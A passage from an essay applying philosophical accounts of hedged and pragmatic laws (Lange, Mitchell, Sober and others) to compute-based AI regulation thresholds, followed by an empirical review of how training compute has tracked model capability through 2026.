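One response is to treat a hedged law as unfinished. Jerry Fodor, defending the laws of psychology, suggested that each has *completers*, further conditions that guarantee the result when added to the stated one. Psychologists may be unable to express these conditions in psychological terms, but a neurologist might be able to express them in neurological ones. For compute, the completer would be a full description of the training run, which again would not help predict the next model's capability.

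Fodor had to loosen the proposal, because the same mental state can take many physical forms, and some of them may have no completer for a given law. He allowed such forms if they had completers for enough *other* laws about the same mental state. Earman and Roberts report that this account wrongly allows the law that thirsty people eat salt, ceteris paribus, because the brain states behind thirst have completers for plenty of other laws about thirst. Arnold Silverberg instead required that sufficiently many of the physical forms have completers for the law in question. This excludes the salt law, but "sufficiently many" is about as vague as "other things being equal".

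Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey asked for less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compared the hedge to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises to explain every exception by an independent factor that also explains something else, and the cheque is no good if they can't. So if a model trained with 10^27 FLOP turns out badly, its developer can't blame the data without other evidence that the data was bad, such as many duplicated documents.

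Earman and Roberts show that this test accepts nonsensical laws. One example is the "law" that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, ceteris paribus. A rubber ball does not conduct because of its molecular structure. That structure also explains how the ball responds to heat, so the explanation is independent in the required sense. Every other sphere that fails to conduct has a similar explanation, so the law passes the test even though shape has nothing to do with conductivity.

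One could defend the claim that AI models with longer names are more capable in the same way. Whenever a model with a long name did badly, its small size might explain the failure, and would also explain why the model was cheap to run. Accounting for every exception to the link between compute and capability is therefore not enough to show that compute matters. Earman and Roberts doubt that philosophers can add a requirement of relevance without assuming the idea of a law that they were trying to explain. Regulators don't have to solve that problem, because scaling laws give them experimental evidence that compute is relevant.

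### Interferences that matter for a purpose

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, argues that the hedge doesn't need a complete list of interferences. On his view, a law can be a reliable policy of inference, meaning that if you expect every *F* to be *G*, you will be close enough to the truth for your purposes. Scientists need to know only about the interferences that occur often enough, and cause large enough errors, to make the policy unreliable. When they discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant, they had not yet justified the theory that gases consist of moving molecules, so they couldn't have listed the effects of the molecules' size or of the forces between them. The law still worked at fairly low pressures and high temperatures, for people who could tolerate some inaccuracy.

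Lange's main example comes from island biogeography, the study of species on islands and other isolated patches of habitat. According to the *area law*, the number of species *S* of a given group that an island supports in the long run depends on its area *A*:

$$S = c\,A^{z}$$

Like a scaling law, this is a power law. If *z* were 0.3, an island ten times as large would have about twice as many species. Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson explained the pattern by migration and extinction. Stray animals are more likely to reach a larger island, and its larger populations are less likely to die out by chance. Ecologists still disagree about the mechanism. In a dissertation, Gooriah attributes the pattern in most studies to random sampling, in which larger islands collect more individuals from the surrounding region. But someone planning a nature reserve can use the law without knowing which explanation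 is right.

The area law has well-known exceptions. A small island may have more species than a large one if it is closer to the mainland or has more varied habitats. Ecologists include both factors in "other things being equal". If the law is accurate enough for their purposes, as Lange assumes for the sake of argument, they don't have to list every other influence.

The constants *c* and *z* are specific to one group of species and one group of islands, such as Indonesian land birds or Antillean beetles, so it would be a mistake to use the area law to compare the birds of a small Indonesian island with the beetles of a large Caribbean one. The constants of a scaling law are likewise specific to one training recipe, so regulators make a similar comparison when they apply one compute threshold to every developer.

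Lange also limits which "what if" questions a science has to answer. Without the Earth's magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life and left every island with no species, whatever its area. This does not count against the area law, because island biogeographers do not treat the Earth's basic physics as a variable. They can also set aside deliberate human intervention, since they study how species spread and evolve without it.

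This test is more lenient than the one in Lange's 1999 papers, which required laws to survive every supposition consistent with them. An engineer forecasting the next run on a fixed recipe might pass the more lenient test. The engineer can ignore the possibility that a rival will find a method a thousand times more efficient, because the forecast isn't about rivals. A legislature has to consider that possibility, because the purpose of a threshold is to decide which companies' models to cover. Deliberate human ingenuity, which a biogeographer may leave out, is most of what an AI regulator has to deal with, so the regulator can't simply assume "other things being equal" as the engineer does.

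Conservationists ran into a similar problem when they applied island theory to patches of forest left by clearing. In a review described in Mongabay's *Island biogeography theory has been surpassed when it comes to forest fragmentation* (2008), the ecologist William Laurance argues that the theory was a useful model but fails to explain the complex changes in these fragments. Lange leaves open whether island biogeography has any laws, since there may be so many significant influences that only a case-by-case approach gives good predictions. If that were true of AI models from different developers, regulators would have to test each model individually, and compute would be of little use even as a filter.

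### Which interferences lawmakers have to name

By Lange's standard, lawmakers have to deal with any interference that is common and large enough to keep putting models on the wrong side of the threshold. They can probably ignore chance differences between two runs of the same recipe. They can also ignore runs ruined by a hardware fault, because developers are unlikely to release the resulting models.

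Four other factors are harder to dismiss: better training methods, better data, distillation from stronger models, and computation while answering. Developers use all four routinely, and the effects need not be enormous to matter. In the invented table, Birch's smaller model overtook Alder's larger 2026 model because its recipe was worth about six times as much compute, near the low end of the gain Heim and Koessler attribute to work after pre-training alone. How large each effect has been in practice is an empirical question, but none looks negligible for a rule based on a single number.

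Lawmakers can account for something that interferes with the link between compute and capability by providing for the models it affects, without writing "other things being equal" into the statute. European regulators can designate a model below the threshold whatever the reason for its unexpected capability. New York's clause on distillation covered only one such reason, and the legislature later dropped it. California's lawmakers included neither provision and rely on the yearly review.

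The AI Act comes close to including a ceteris paribus clause where it describes the developments that should lead the European Commission to change the threshold, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The words "such as" leave the list open, which is not a defect on Lange's view, because readers can judge well enough what else would count. His example is that no one but an aristocrat became an officer in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, showed unusual gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that".

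But the two European examples affect the threshold in different ways. Better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. More efficient hardware only makes each operation cheaper. That brings more models over the threshold, which matters if the Commission wants to cover only the leading ones, but it doesn't make compute a worse guide to what a model can do.

### When an explanation becomes an excuse

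An open list of exceptions can be abused. Lange imagines someone called Jones who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus. Jones tries, fails, and explains that the claim did not cover muddy tracks, leg injuries "or something like that". On a dry track and in good health, Jones fails again, and this time blames the date of the race, the third Sunday in March. This second excuse shows that Jones's claim never had a definite meaning.

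Earman and Roberts worry that a whole scientific community could behave like Jones, quietly changing what counts as an interference as new data comes in. They want scientists to state the content of a law before testing it, without vague escape clauses. Lange replies that explicit wording would not prevent this. Chemists hold that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, and they could make the exceptions explicit by adding "unless it is a network solid or a polymer". They could still protect the law from DNA, whose proportions vary, by calling DNA a polymer. They should not do so, because polymers in the original sense consist of many identical units, and DNA does not.

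Lange requires that people be able to justify calling something a disturbing factor without first finding out whether the prediction came true. For compute thresholds, this means identifying the interference without looking at the model's test scores. If a small model does surprisingly well and the developer's records show that it learned from the outputs of a much larger one, distillation is a genuine explanation. But a defender of the threshold who credits a new method, with the surprising score as the only evidence for it, is making an excuse.

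Even when every exception to a rule has a genuine explanation, there can be too many exceptions to rely on the rule. Suppose nine out of ten of Jones's races really take place in deep mud. Jones may be telling the truth about the four-minute mile, but a coach who needs a fast time on Saturday should still pick someone else. Similarly, regulators might explain every model that the threshold sorts wrongly, yet there could still be too many such models to justify sorting by compute.

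According to Earman and Roberts, philosophers usually take a ceteris paribus law to be a generalization that is at least approximately true in most of its intended applications. They doubt that psychologists or economists can say exactly what "most of the intended applications" means. A regulator is better placed, because the statute defines which models it is meant to cover, and someone can count how many of them the threshold misclassifies.

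Their account also requires that practitioners be unable to produce violations of the regularity systematically with the techniques of their own field. This condition is harder for the link between compute and capability to meet, because AI developers with access to a strong model can distill it into a much smaller one that beats models trained with more compute. Lawmakers can exclude such cases by naming distillation, but a regulator then has to find out how each model was trained and can no longer apply the rule by counting operations alone.

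## Mitchell's pragmatic laws: stability, strength and abstraction

A regulator who lists what can interfere with the link between compute and capability has begun to describe the conditions under which the link holds. Mitchell thinks philosophers should describe every scientific generalization this way. She asks which conditions a generalization depends on, how long they are likely to last, and what people can do with the generalization while they last. She spends little effort on deciding which generalizations count as laws.

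### Three ways to look for laws

Mitchell describes three strategies for finding out whether a science has laws. The *normative* strategy is to start with a definition of a law and check each generalization against it. The *paradigmatic* strategy is to start with accepted examples, usually from physics, and look for generalizations that resemble them. The *pragmatic* strategy, which Mitchell prefers, is to ask what people use laws for and how far a given generalization serves the same purposes.

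Beatty and Lange both start from a standard that a law must meet, and the compute-capability regularity fails it. Mitchell objects that almost everything scientists rely on fails such standards too. They put Mendel's law in the same category as the statement about the coins in Goodman's pocket, even though breeders can use Mendel's law to make plans and the statement about the coins is of no use to anyone.

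Scaling laws seem at first to do better under the paradigmatic strategy, because they are power laws like Kleiber's law in biology. Kleiber's law, which Mitchell mentions, relates an animal's metabolic rate to the 3/4 power of its body mass. But comparing examples doesn't tell us what makes them laws, so we can't know which resemblances matter. Raerinne (2013), in *Stability and lawlikeness*, shows that philosophers disagree even about the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. They disagree about whether it is true and whether it is an empirical finding or a definition.

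Mitchell names three uses for a law: prediction, explanation and intervention. A regulator who expects a model trained with 10^27 FLOP to be highly capable is using the link between compute and capability to predict. An analyst who attributes a model's success to the size of its training run is using it to explain, and a developer who buys more chips to get a better model is using it to intervene.

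A generalization can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another. Raerinne's example is the barometer, whose readings predict storms but neither cause nor explain them. A compute threshold needs mainly prediction, because it is used to pick out models for scrutiny. Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, notes that a policy can rest on a relation that isn't causal, and distinguishes policies that manipulate something from policies that only select.

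Legislatures already base rules on generalizations that most people would not call laws of nature. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, and small, isolated populations are more likely to go extinct. Plutynski points out in *Sometimes You Ride the Pegasus, Sometimes You Take the Road* that both are so well established that they support federal rules on cigarette advertising and endangered species.

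### Sober's formula

Mitchell worked out her view of background conditions partly in an exchange with Elliott Sober. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, took Beatty's thesis that biological generalizations are contingent results of evolution and wrote it as a formula:

$$\underset{t_0}{I}\;\rightarrow\;\underset{t_1\ \text{to}\ t_2}{[\text{if } P \text{ then } Q]}$$

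"If *P* then *Q*" is the generalization, and *I* is the set of conditions that made it true. If *I* holds at time *t*₀, the generalization holds during a later period, from *t*₁ to *t*₂. In Mendel's case, *P* is being a sexual organism, *Q* is producing eggs or sperm in the 50:50 ratio, and *I* is the evolutionary history that made the ratio common.

Sober agrees that "if *P* then *Q*" is contingent, because it depends on *I*, but he sees no reason to think the whole formula depends on anything. Beatty says that evolution *caused* the 50:50 ratio, and scientists normally expect to find a non-contingent generalization behind a causal connection. The whole formula might even be a mathematical truth, like some theorems about natural selection that Sober is willing to count as laws. So he takes a contingent generalization in biology as a sign of a non-contingent one behind it.

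Mitchell finds no error in Sober's logic, but she objects to how much he represents with the single letter *I*. For Mendel's law, *I* requires that a mutation for fair segregation appeared and that the environment made it fitter than its rivals. It also requires that no harmful side effects outweighed this advantage and that no migration, further mutation or bad luck cancelled it. The arrow is just as misleading, because a very small difference in *I* could have led to a very different result.

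Mitchell contrasts Mendel's law with Fourier's law of heat conduction, which also depends on a condition, namely that the universe is not at the same temperature throughout. That condition was settled in the first few minutes after the universe began and will hold until the universe runs down completely, so writing it into the law is a formality. Sober's notation makes the two laws look alike, which Mitchell compares to describing the differences between Beatty, Sober and Brandon by drawing them as stick figures.

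A formula of this kind could easily mislead lawmakers. Let *P* be "this model took more training compute than that one" and *Q* be "this model is more capable". If *I* stands for whatever makes *Q* follow from *P*, the formula is as uninformative as "unless something interferes". A legislature needs to know what *I* contains and whether it will last. Sober's version also specifies *I* only at the start, but Mendel's ratio will hold only as long as conditions continue to favour it. The conditions behind the link between compute and capability must persist too.

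*I* is distinct from *P*. A flat sheet of uranium can weigh as much as a uranium sphere 100 metres across, but it is not an exception to the claim that no such spheres exist, because it isn't a sphere. Similarly, a company that trains a small, weak model has neither broken the compute-capability regularity nor changed the conditions behind it, but a company that learns to get a large model's abilities out of a small training run has changed those conditions.

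### What the compute-capability regularity depends on

Written out, *I* has at least six parts in the case of compute:

| Condition | What has to stay true | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The methods in use keep improving with scale, and rival developers' methods are about equally efficient | A method that stops improving with scale, or a much better one that only some developers have |
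| Data | Developers can find enough good data for larger runs, and few of them train on a stronger model's outputs | A shortage of text, or widespread distillation |
| Use of compute | Most of the computation that makes a model capable takes place during training | Models that compute for much longer before they answer |
| Hardware | An operation is worth about the same whichever chip performs it | A switch by some developers to less precise arithmetic |
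| Developers | The companies that can afford the largest runs know how to use them | A rich newcomer that wastes its compute |
| Measurement | The tests cover the abilities that matter and can still tell models apart | Leading models that all score near the maximum, or that saw the questions in training |

The entry for hardware concerns numerical precision. Chips can perform more operations per second when the numbers are less precise, and the European and Californian definitions count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches to less precise arithmetic may therefore get less from each operation, although the legal count stays the same.

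Measurement differs from the other five conditions because it can change without any change in the models. If every leading model scores 98 out of 100 on a test, the models with more compute will no longer do noticeably better on it. The link between compute and capability will seem to have failed, but only because the test has become too easy.

The conditions also affect one another, much as Mitchell describes for biology. If developers run short of text, some will generate training data with their strongest models. That makes developers' methods less alike, so a change in the data condition also affects the method condition.

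The list may also be incomplete, because people tend to overlook a condition that has never varied. In Mitchell's example, physicists usually regarded the spontaneous emission of light by excited atoms as an inherent property of matter, until it turned out that placing an atom between mirrors could almost eliminate the emission. It had depended on the atom's surroundings all along. Something similar happened with compute. Whether one counted fine-tuning hardly mattered while it took very little of the computation, but it matters a good deal once developers use a lot of compute in the later phases.

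### From mass-energy to the coins

Mitchell uses *stability* to mean how far a generalization's background conditions persist across space and time. She arranges generalizations by their stability along a "continuum of contingency".

Conservation of mass-energy is at the top, because physicists believe that it applies throughout space and time. Conservation of mass, which Lavoisier published in 1789, is just below. It fails in nuclear reactions, where matter turns into energy, but scientists still use it every day. Mitchell concludes that a law can have exceptions and remain useful, provided its users have some idea of where it applies. The second law of thermodynamics is next. Under this law, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of a closed system does not decrease. A decrease is possible, but physicists can calculate its probability, which is small enough to ignore.

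The statement about uranium spheres comes a little further down, followed by Galileo's law of free fall, which depends on the mass of the Earth. Mitchell writes that falling bodies would accelerate four times as fast if the Earth's core were lead instead of iron. That looks far too high, because lead is only about 1.4 times as dense as iron and the core makes up about a third of the Earth's mass, which suggests an increase of roughly 15%. But she is right that the number in Galileo's law depends on how the planet happened to form.

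The statement that no gold sphere is 100 metres across ranks below the law of free fall in stability but above Mendel's laws. A standard example of an accidental generalization is therefore more stable than some of the best-known laws in biology. The amount of gold on Earth depends on how stars made the heavy elements and how the solar system formed, whereas natural selection could still undo Mendel's 50:50 ratio. The generalization about the coins in Goodman's pocket ranks last, because anyone could make it false by adding a quarter.

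The link between compute and capability is less stable than Mendel's laws but more stable than the generalization about the coins in a pocket. It has been observed for far less time than Mendel's ratio, and many well-funded people are looking for methods that would break it. But breaking it is harder than putting a quarter in the pocket, because a developer would have to find a much better method and keep it from larger rivals, at least for a while.

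Lange denies that any continuum connects accidents with laws, but lawmakers only need to compare one accident with another.

### The other dimensions

Mitchell compares generalizations on several dimensions, including stability and *strength*. Strength is how tightly *P* determines *Q*. It ranges from a low probability to certainty, and from several possible outcomes to just one. A generalization can be stable without being strong. For example, a fair coin lands heads half the time in every country and century, but knowing this does little to help predict the next toss.

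Stability and strength concern the world itself, while Mitchell's other dimensions concern how people represent it. *Abstraction* is how much detail a description leaves out. Hydrogen and oxygen each come in three forms of different weight, so there are 18 kinds of water molecule. A chemist may need to tell them apart, because replacing ordinary hydrogen with a heavier form can slow a reaction. Someone studying the tides should ignore the difference. According to Mitchell, how much detail to include depends only on the problem at hand.

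Lawmakers face the same choice, and it affects stability and strength as well. The least abstract generalization they could use is a scaling law for a single training recipe. It is strong enough for developers to forecast a very large run from small ones, but it lasts only as long as the recipe. A more abstract claim is that 10^26 FLOP gives a certain level of capability, whatever the recipe, but this goes out of date as methods improve.

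An even more abstract claim is that, among models of the same period, those with more compute are mostly more capable, whatever level they reach. The word "mostly" makes this claim weak, but it has held through many changes of method since 2010. A threshold with a relative aim can rest on it, but one with an absolute aim must rest on the less stable claim about capability levels.

Under *simplicity*, Mitchell mentions rules of thumb such as those of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the Earth. Sailors can navigate by them even though the theory is wrong. A compute threshold is about as simple as a rule can be, since it compares one quantity with one number.

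*Cognitive manageability* is whether people can work with a generalization. Before fast computers, scientists had to keep to linear equations they could solve. Compute thresholds also do well on this criterion, because a developer can estimate total compute before training begins. A formula that corrected for data quality and training method might sort models better, but officials would struggle to apply it and would need information that companies keep secret.

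In 1997 Mitchell also listed *accuracy suited to the purpose*, which she dropped from her 2000 list. To wipe out an insect pest, it may be enough to know roughly that a certain chemical kills it, but making bees more fertile may require knowing in detail how they reproduce. *The landscape of integrative pluralism* (Mitchell 2023) similarly separates how well a model fits the data from how well it serves people's aims. As with the pest and the bees, the regularity behind a compute threshold could be accurate enough for a duty to notify a regulator but far too rough for a ban on releasing a model.

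The link between compute and capability therefore does best on the dimensions that make a rule easy to apply, and much less well on stability and strength. Officials who find a compute threshold convenient could easily overestimate how reliable it is.

### Carrying the evidence along

If a law held everywhere and always, people could apply it without knowing the experiments behind it. Hardly any law does, so Mitchell says that users applying a generalization to a new case need evidence from the cases where scientists established it. How much they need depends on how stable the law's conditions are: "As the conditions required become less stable, more information is required for application."

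Even the ideal gas law needs some information of this kind, which the equation *PV* = *nRT* does not contain. The law applies when the energy of the interactions between molecules is almost negligible compared with the energy of their motion, and a laboratory has to work out what that means for a particular gas at a particular temperature and pressure. The law also fails when there are very few molecules.

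Readers learn even less from a number in a statute, and numbers are easy to copy. The 10^26 figure has passed from President Biden's executive order into California and New York law. By Mitchell's principle, each legislature that borrows the figure needs fresh evidence that the conditions behind it still hold. That evidence would include which models the regularity was based on, how their developers trained them, which tests measured their abilities, and how many exceptions there were.

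Applying the regularity to a different kind of model requires even more evidence. The executive order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. These models learn from different data, and "capable" means something different for them, so evidence from language models offers little support for that threshold.

Plutynski describes the same difficulty in medicine. To treat a patient, a doctor has to know which causal relationships are stable given the background conditions, and often can't tell which of those conditions the patient meets. Regulators face a similar problem because developers hold most of the information about methods and data. The less stable the link between compute and capability, the more a regulator needs to know about a model's design and data to judge its capability from compute. This undermines one of the main reasons for choosing compute, which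 is that an outsider can check it without that information.

### Does "law" still mean anything?

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, objects that Mitchell's account threatens to treat any regularity that happens to hold as a law, though perhaps one with very little stability. Leuridan defends Mitchell, but his definitions are open to the same objection. He calls a regularity pragmatic if it has *some* degree of stability and strength, and he calls a generalization that describes such a regularity a pragmatic law. The generalization about the coins in Goodman's pocket seems to meet this definition.

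Leuridan gives two reasons for accepting this. The first is that scientists use the word loosely. In the early 1900s the geneticist William Bateson knew that the laws of heredity had exceptions but still called them laws. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues later explained many of the exceptions, for example by showing that some genes tend to be inherited together. Much of classical genetics consisted of finding out when Mendel's laws hold and how strongly. Leuridan argues that geneticists would have gained nothing by announcing that Mendel's laws were not laws.

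His other reason is that acting on weak or unstable regularities can save lives. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared the customers of two water companies. There were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with badly polluted water, against 5 per 10,000 supplied with water free of sewage. The link was weak, since at least 99% of the houses with polluted water had no deaths, but a fourteenfold difference was a good reason to act. Leuridan's example of an unstable link is arsenic, which causes skin cancer in people. When the statistician Austin Bradford Hill wrote about it in 1965, nobody had been able to show the same effect in any other animal, but that hardly matters for protecting workers.

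Andersen, in *Every View is a View From Somewhere*, answers the objection by arguing that properties such as stability come in degrees but lawhood does not. A generalization that holds almost everywhere is no more of a law than one that holds in a small domain. Both are laws if people can use them to work out what must, could and could not happen within their limits.

Even with these replies, the word "law" no longer guarantees quality, and Leuridan says he would be willing to give it up. Lawmakers would lose little, because they can't infer from the name "scaling law" whether a curve will hold next year, and they would have to examine the conditions it depends on in any case.

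### Enough stability, and of what kind?

A harder complaint to answer is that Mitchell ranks generalizations without saying how much stability is enough. Her continuum has no units and no threshold below which people should stop relying on a generalization. Woodward does set a threshold for explanation, and he thinks the statement about the coins falls below it and so explains nothing.

Mitchell's writings suggest the reply that a cut-off makes sense only for a particular use. Someone trying to find the Capitol in Washington will get no help from a full-sized replica of the city, or from a map of the United States on which Washington is a dot. Leuridan likewise asks whether a regularity is stable or strong enough for a particular application. This seems right, but lawmakers still have to say what a threshold is for and which errors they can accept before they can use Mitchell's dimensions.

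Regulators also have to decide what kind of stability they want. Raerinne distinguishes seven kinds, including *inertia* (the ability to resist change when background conditions change), *persistence* (how long something survives such changes) and *elasticity* (how quickly it recovers from them). Raerinne doesn't think persistence or elasticity could make a regularity a law, because they are only about time, but time is what matters for a statute that someone reviews every year.

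An ecological experiment shows that part of a system can recover while another does not. Researchers removed the animals from several small islands and watched new ones arrive. The number of species on each island settled back towards an equilibrium, but the mix of species kept changing, at least in the first years.

The link between compute and capability could behave in the same way. Suppose a small laboratory finds a much better method and overtakes its larger rivals. If the rivals learn the method within a year, the models with the most compute will lead again, and a threshold meant to catch the leaders will work as it did before. But a given dangerous skill will still take less compute than it used to, so a threshold meant to catch every model with that skill will keep missing some until lawmakers lower it.

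## How well the link has held up to 2026

AI developers have changed their methods several times since 2020, and there is now enough data to see how much those changes have weakened the link between compute and capability. Testing this requires a compute figure and a capability score for each model, and both are hard to get. Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from chip counts, prices or model size. Capability has no natural unit, and models improve so fast that any one test soon becomes too easy.

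The research group Epoch AI deals with the lack of a unit by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a version for mathematics questions assigns each model *i* an ability *θᵢ*, and each question *j* a difficulty *bⱼ* and a slope *aⱼ*. It then looks for the values that best fit the rule

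$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The index's scale is fixed by definition, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a point has meaning only on that scale. The other common measure is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

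### One recipe at several sizes

The link is tightest when a developer keeps the method fixed and only trains a bigger model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had forecast the model's final prediction error from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth.

Researchers have had to correct the curves themselves. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally. Their model Chinchilla used about as much training compute as the earlier Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters, trained on more than four times as much text, and performed better. Chinchilla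 scores 111 on the index and Gopher scores 104. The new results still followed power laws, but they overturned the advice developers had drawn from the 2020 curves.

Meta's Llama models allow a rough check of whether capability, as well as prediction error, improves with compute. Meta trained all four sizes of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. In the scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters get 94, 103, 103 and 114. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens each, get 115, 125 and 128.

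More compute went with a higher score in both families, apart from a near tie in the middle of the Llama 2 range. But ten times the compute added 19 points in Llama 2, while fifty times the compute added only 12 in Llama 3.1. The exact gains are not very informative because the scores are uncertain (the interval for the largest Llama 3.1 model runs from 115 to 131). Even so, these results give weak support to any rule that depends on a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute.

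Comparing recipes at small scale can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in method do little or nothing for small runs and help more as compute grows. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might be worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times in a run of 10^25. A developer who tested it only on small runs could easily dismiss it. Such improvements favour whoever trains the largest models, so they tend to keep models trained with more compute ahead, even though they change what a given amount of compute produces.

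### From prediction error to ability

Two companies published data on the second step, from prediction error to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pre-training error of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use this measure for shared safety limits. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but objects to basing a limit on it.

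Neither curve tests the first step, from compute to error, because both companies plotted error against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Raschka also explains that the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. OpenAI's test text is a sample of its own code. GPT-4o's error on it was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

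That error doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that comes after pre-training. Kaplan compared the error with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The figures below appear in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies used different test texts, so their errors aren't comparable.

| Model | Pre-training error | AECI score |
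|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. A limit on prediction error would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3.

Text-prediction error tracks capability much better when models get similar training afterwards. 机器之心 also gives the error and capability score for seven Anthropic models that date from June 2026 or later, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower error has the higher capability score. The exception is an internal model from August that predicted text better than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower.

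The relationship between error and capability can change within a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. Researchers disagree about what the difference means, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

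The earlier, flat part of the curve is just as much a problem for anyone who relies on scaling laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Over the same period, the company's index score rose from 126 to 152. A scaling law forecasts prediction error, so even a perfect one would have missed most of that rise. The data are open to doubt, however, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

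### Rival developers in the same year

A regulator has to compare models from different companies. Epoch AI's data include eight models from 2025 for which there is both a numerical estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon (minutes) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 23 | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 27 | 139.3 |
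| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 31 | 141.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | 54 | 145.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 42 | 139.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 56 | 141.6 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 137 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110 | 147.4 |

These models form 27 pairs that differ in compute. The model with more compute has the longer time horizon in 25 of them and the higher index score in 22. If one adds the five models in the data from 2023 and 2024, the model with more compute has the longer time horizon in only 57 of 76 pairs. Compute was thus a much better guide to which of two models was stronger when both came from the same year.

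Eight models are a small sample, and three of them are closely related models from one company. Several compute figures are rough, but the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have to be about seven times too high for that model to have used less compute than gpt-oss-120b. The table leaves out models such as GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, because those estimates are based on the assumption that compute and capability are linked.

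The most serious exception is among the leading models. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 did slightly better on both measures with about an eighth of the compute. The plausible range for GPT-5's compute is 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so even the highest figure is less than half the estimate for Grok 4. The difference in performance is less certain, because the intervals around the two time horizons overlap widely. But a regulator trying to cover the leading models would need to include both, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover Grok 4 and probably miss GPT-5.

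The three models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP have the three longest time horizons. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which is below the threshold, has a time horizon only two minutes shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and it scores higher than Claude on the index.

One reason for exceptions is that rivals adopt new methods at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause. If so, Anthropic lacked the full benefit of a major improvement for about a year, during which a comparison by compute alone would have favoured the wrong company's models.

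### The same compute in different years

Rising algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, so 10^26 FLOP does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper on which Epoch AI built its index, estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 3 × 10^24 in two.

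OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range from 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, and had a time horizon of about five minutes. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which took less than a quarter as much compute and had a time horizon of 42 minutes. A regulation with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not gpt-oss-120b, even though gpt-oss-120b is more capable.

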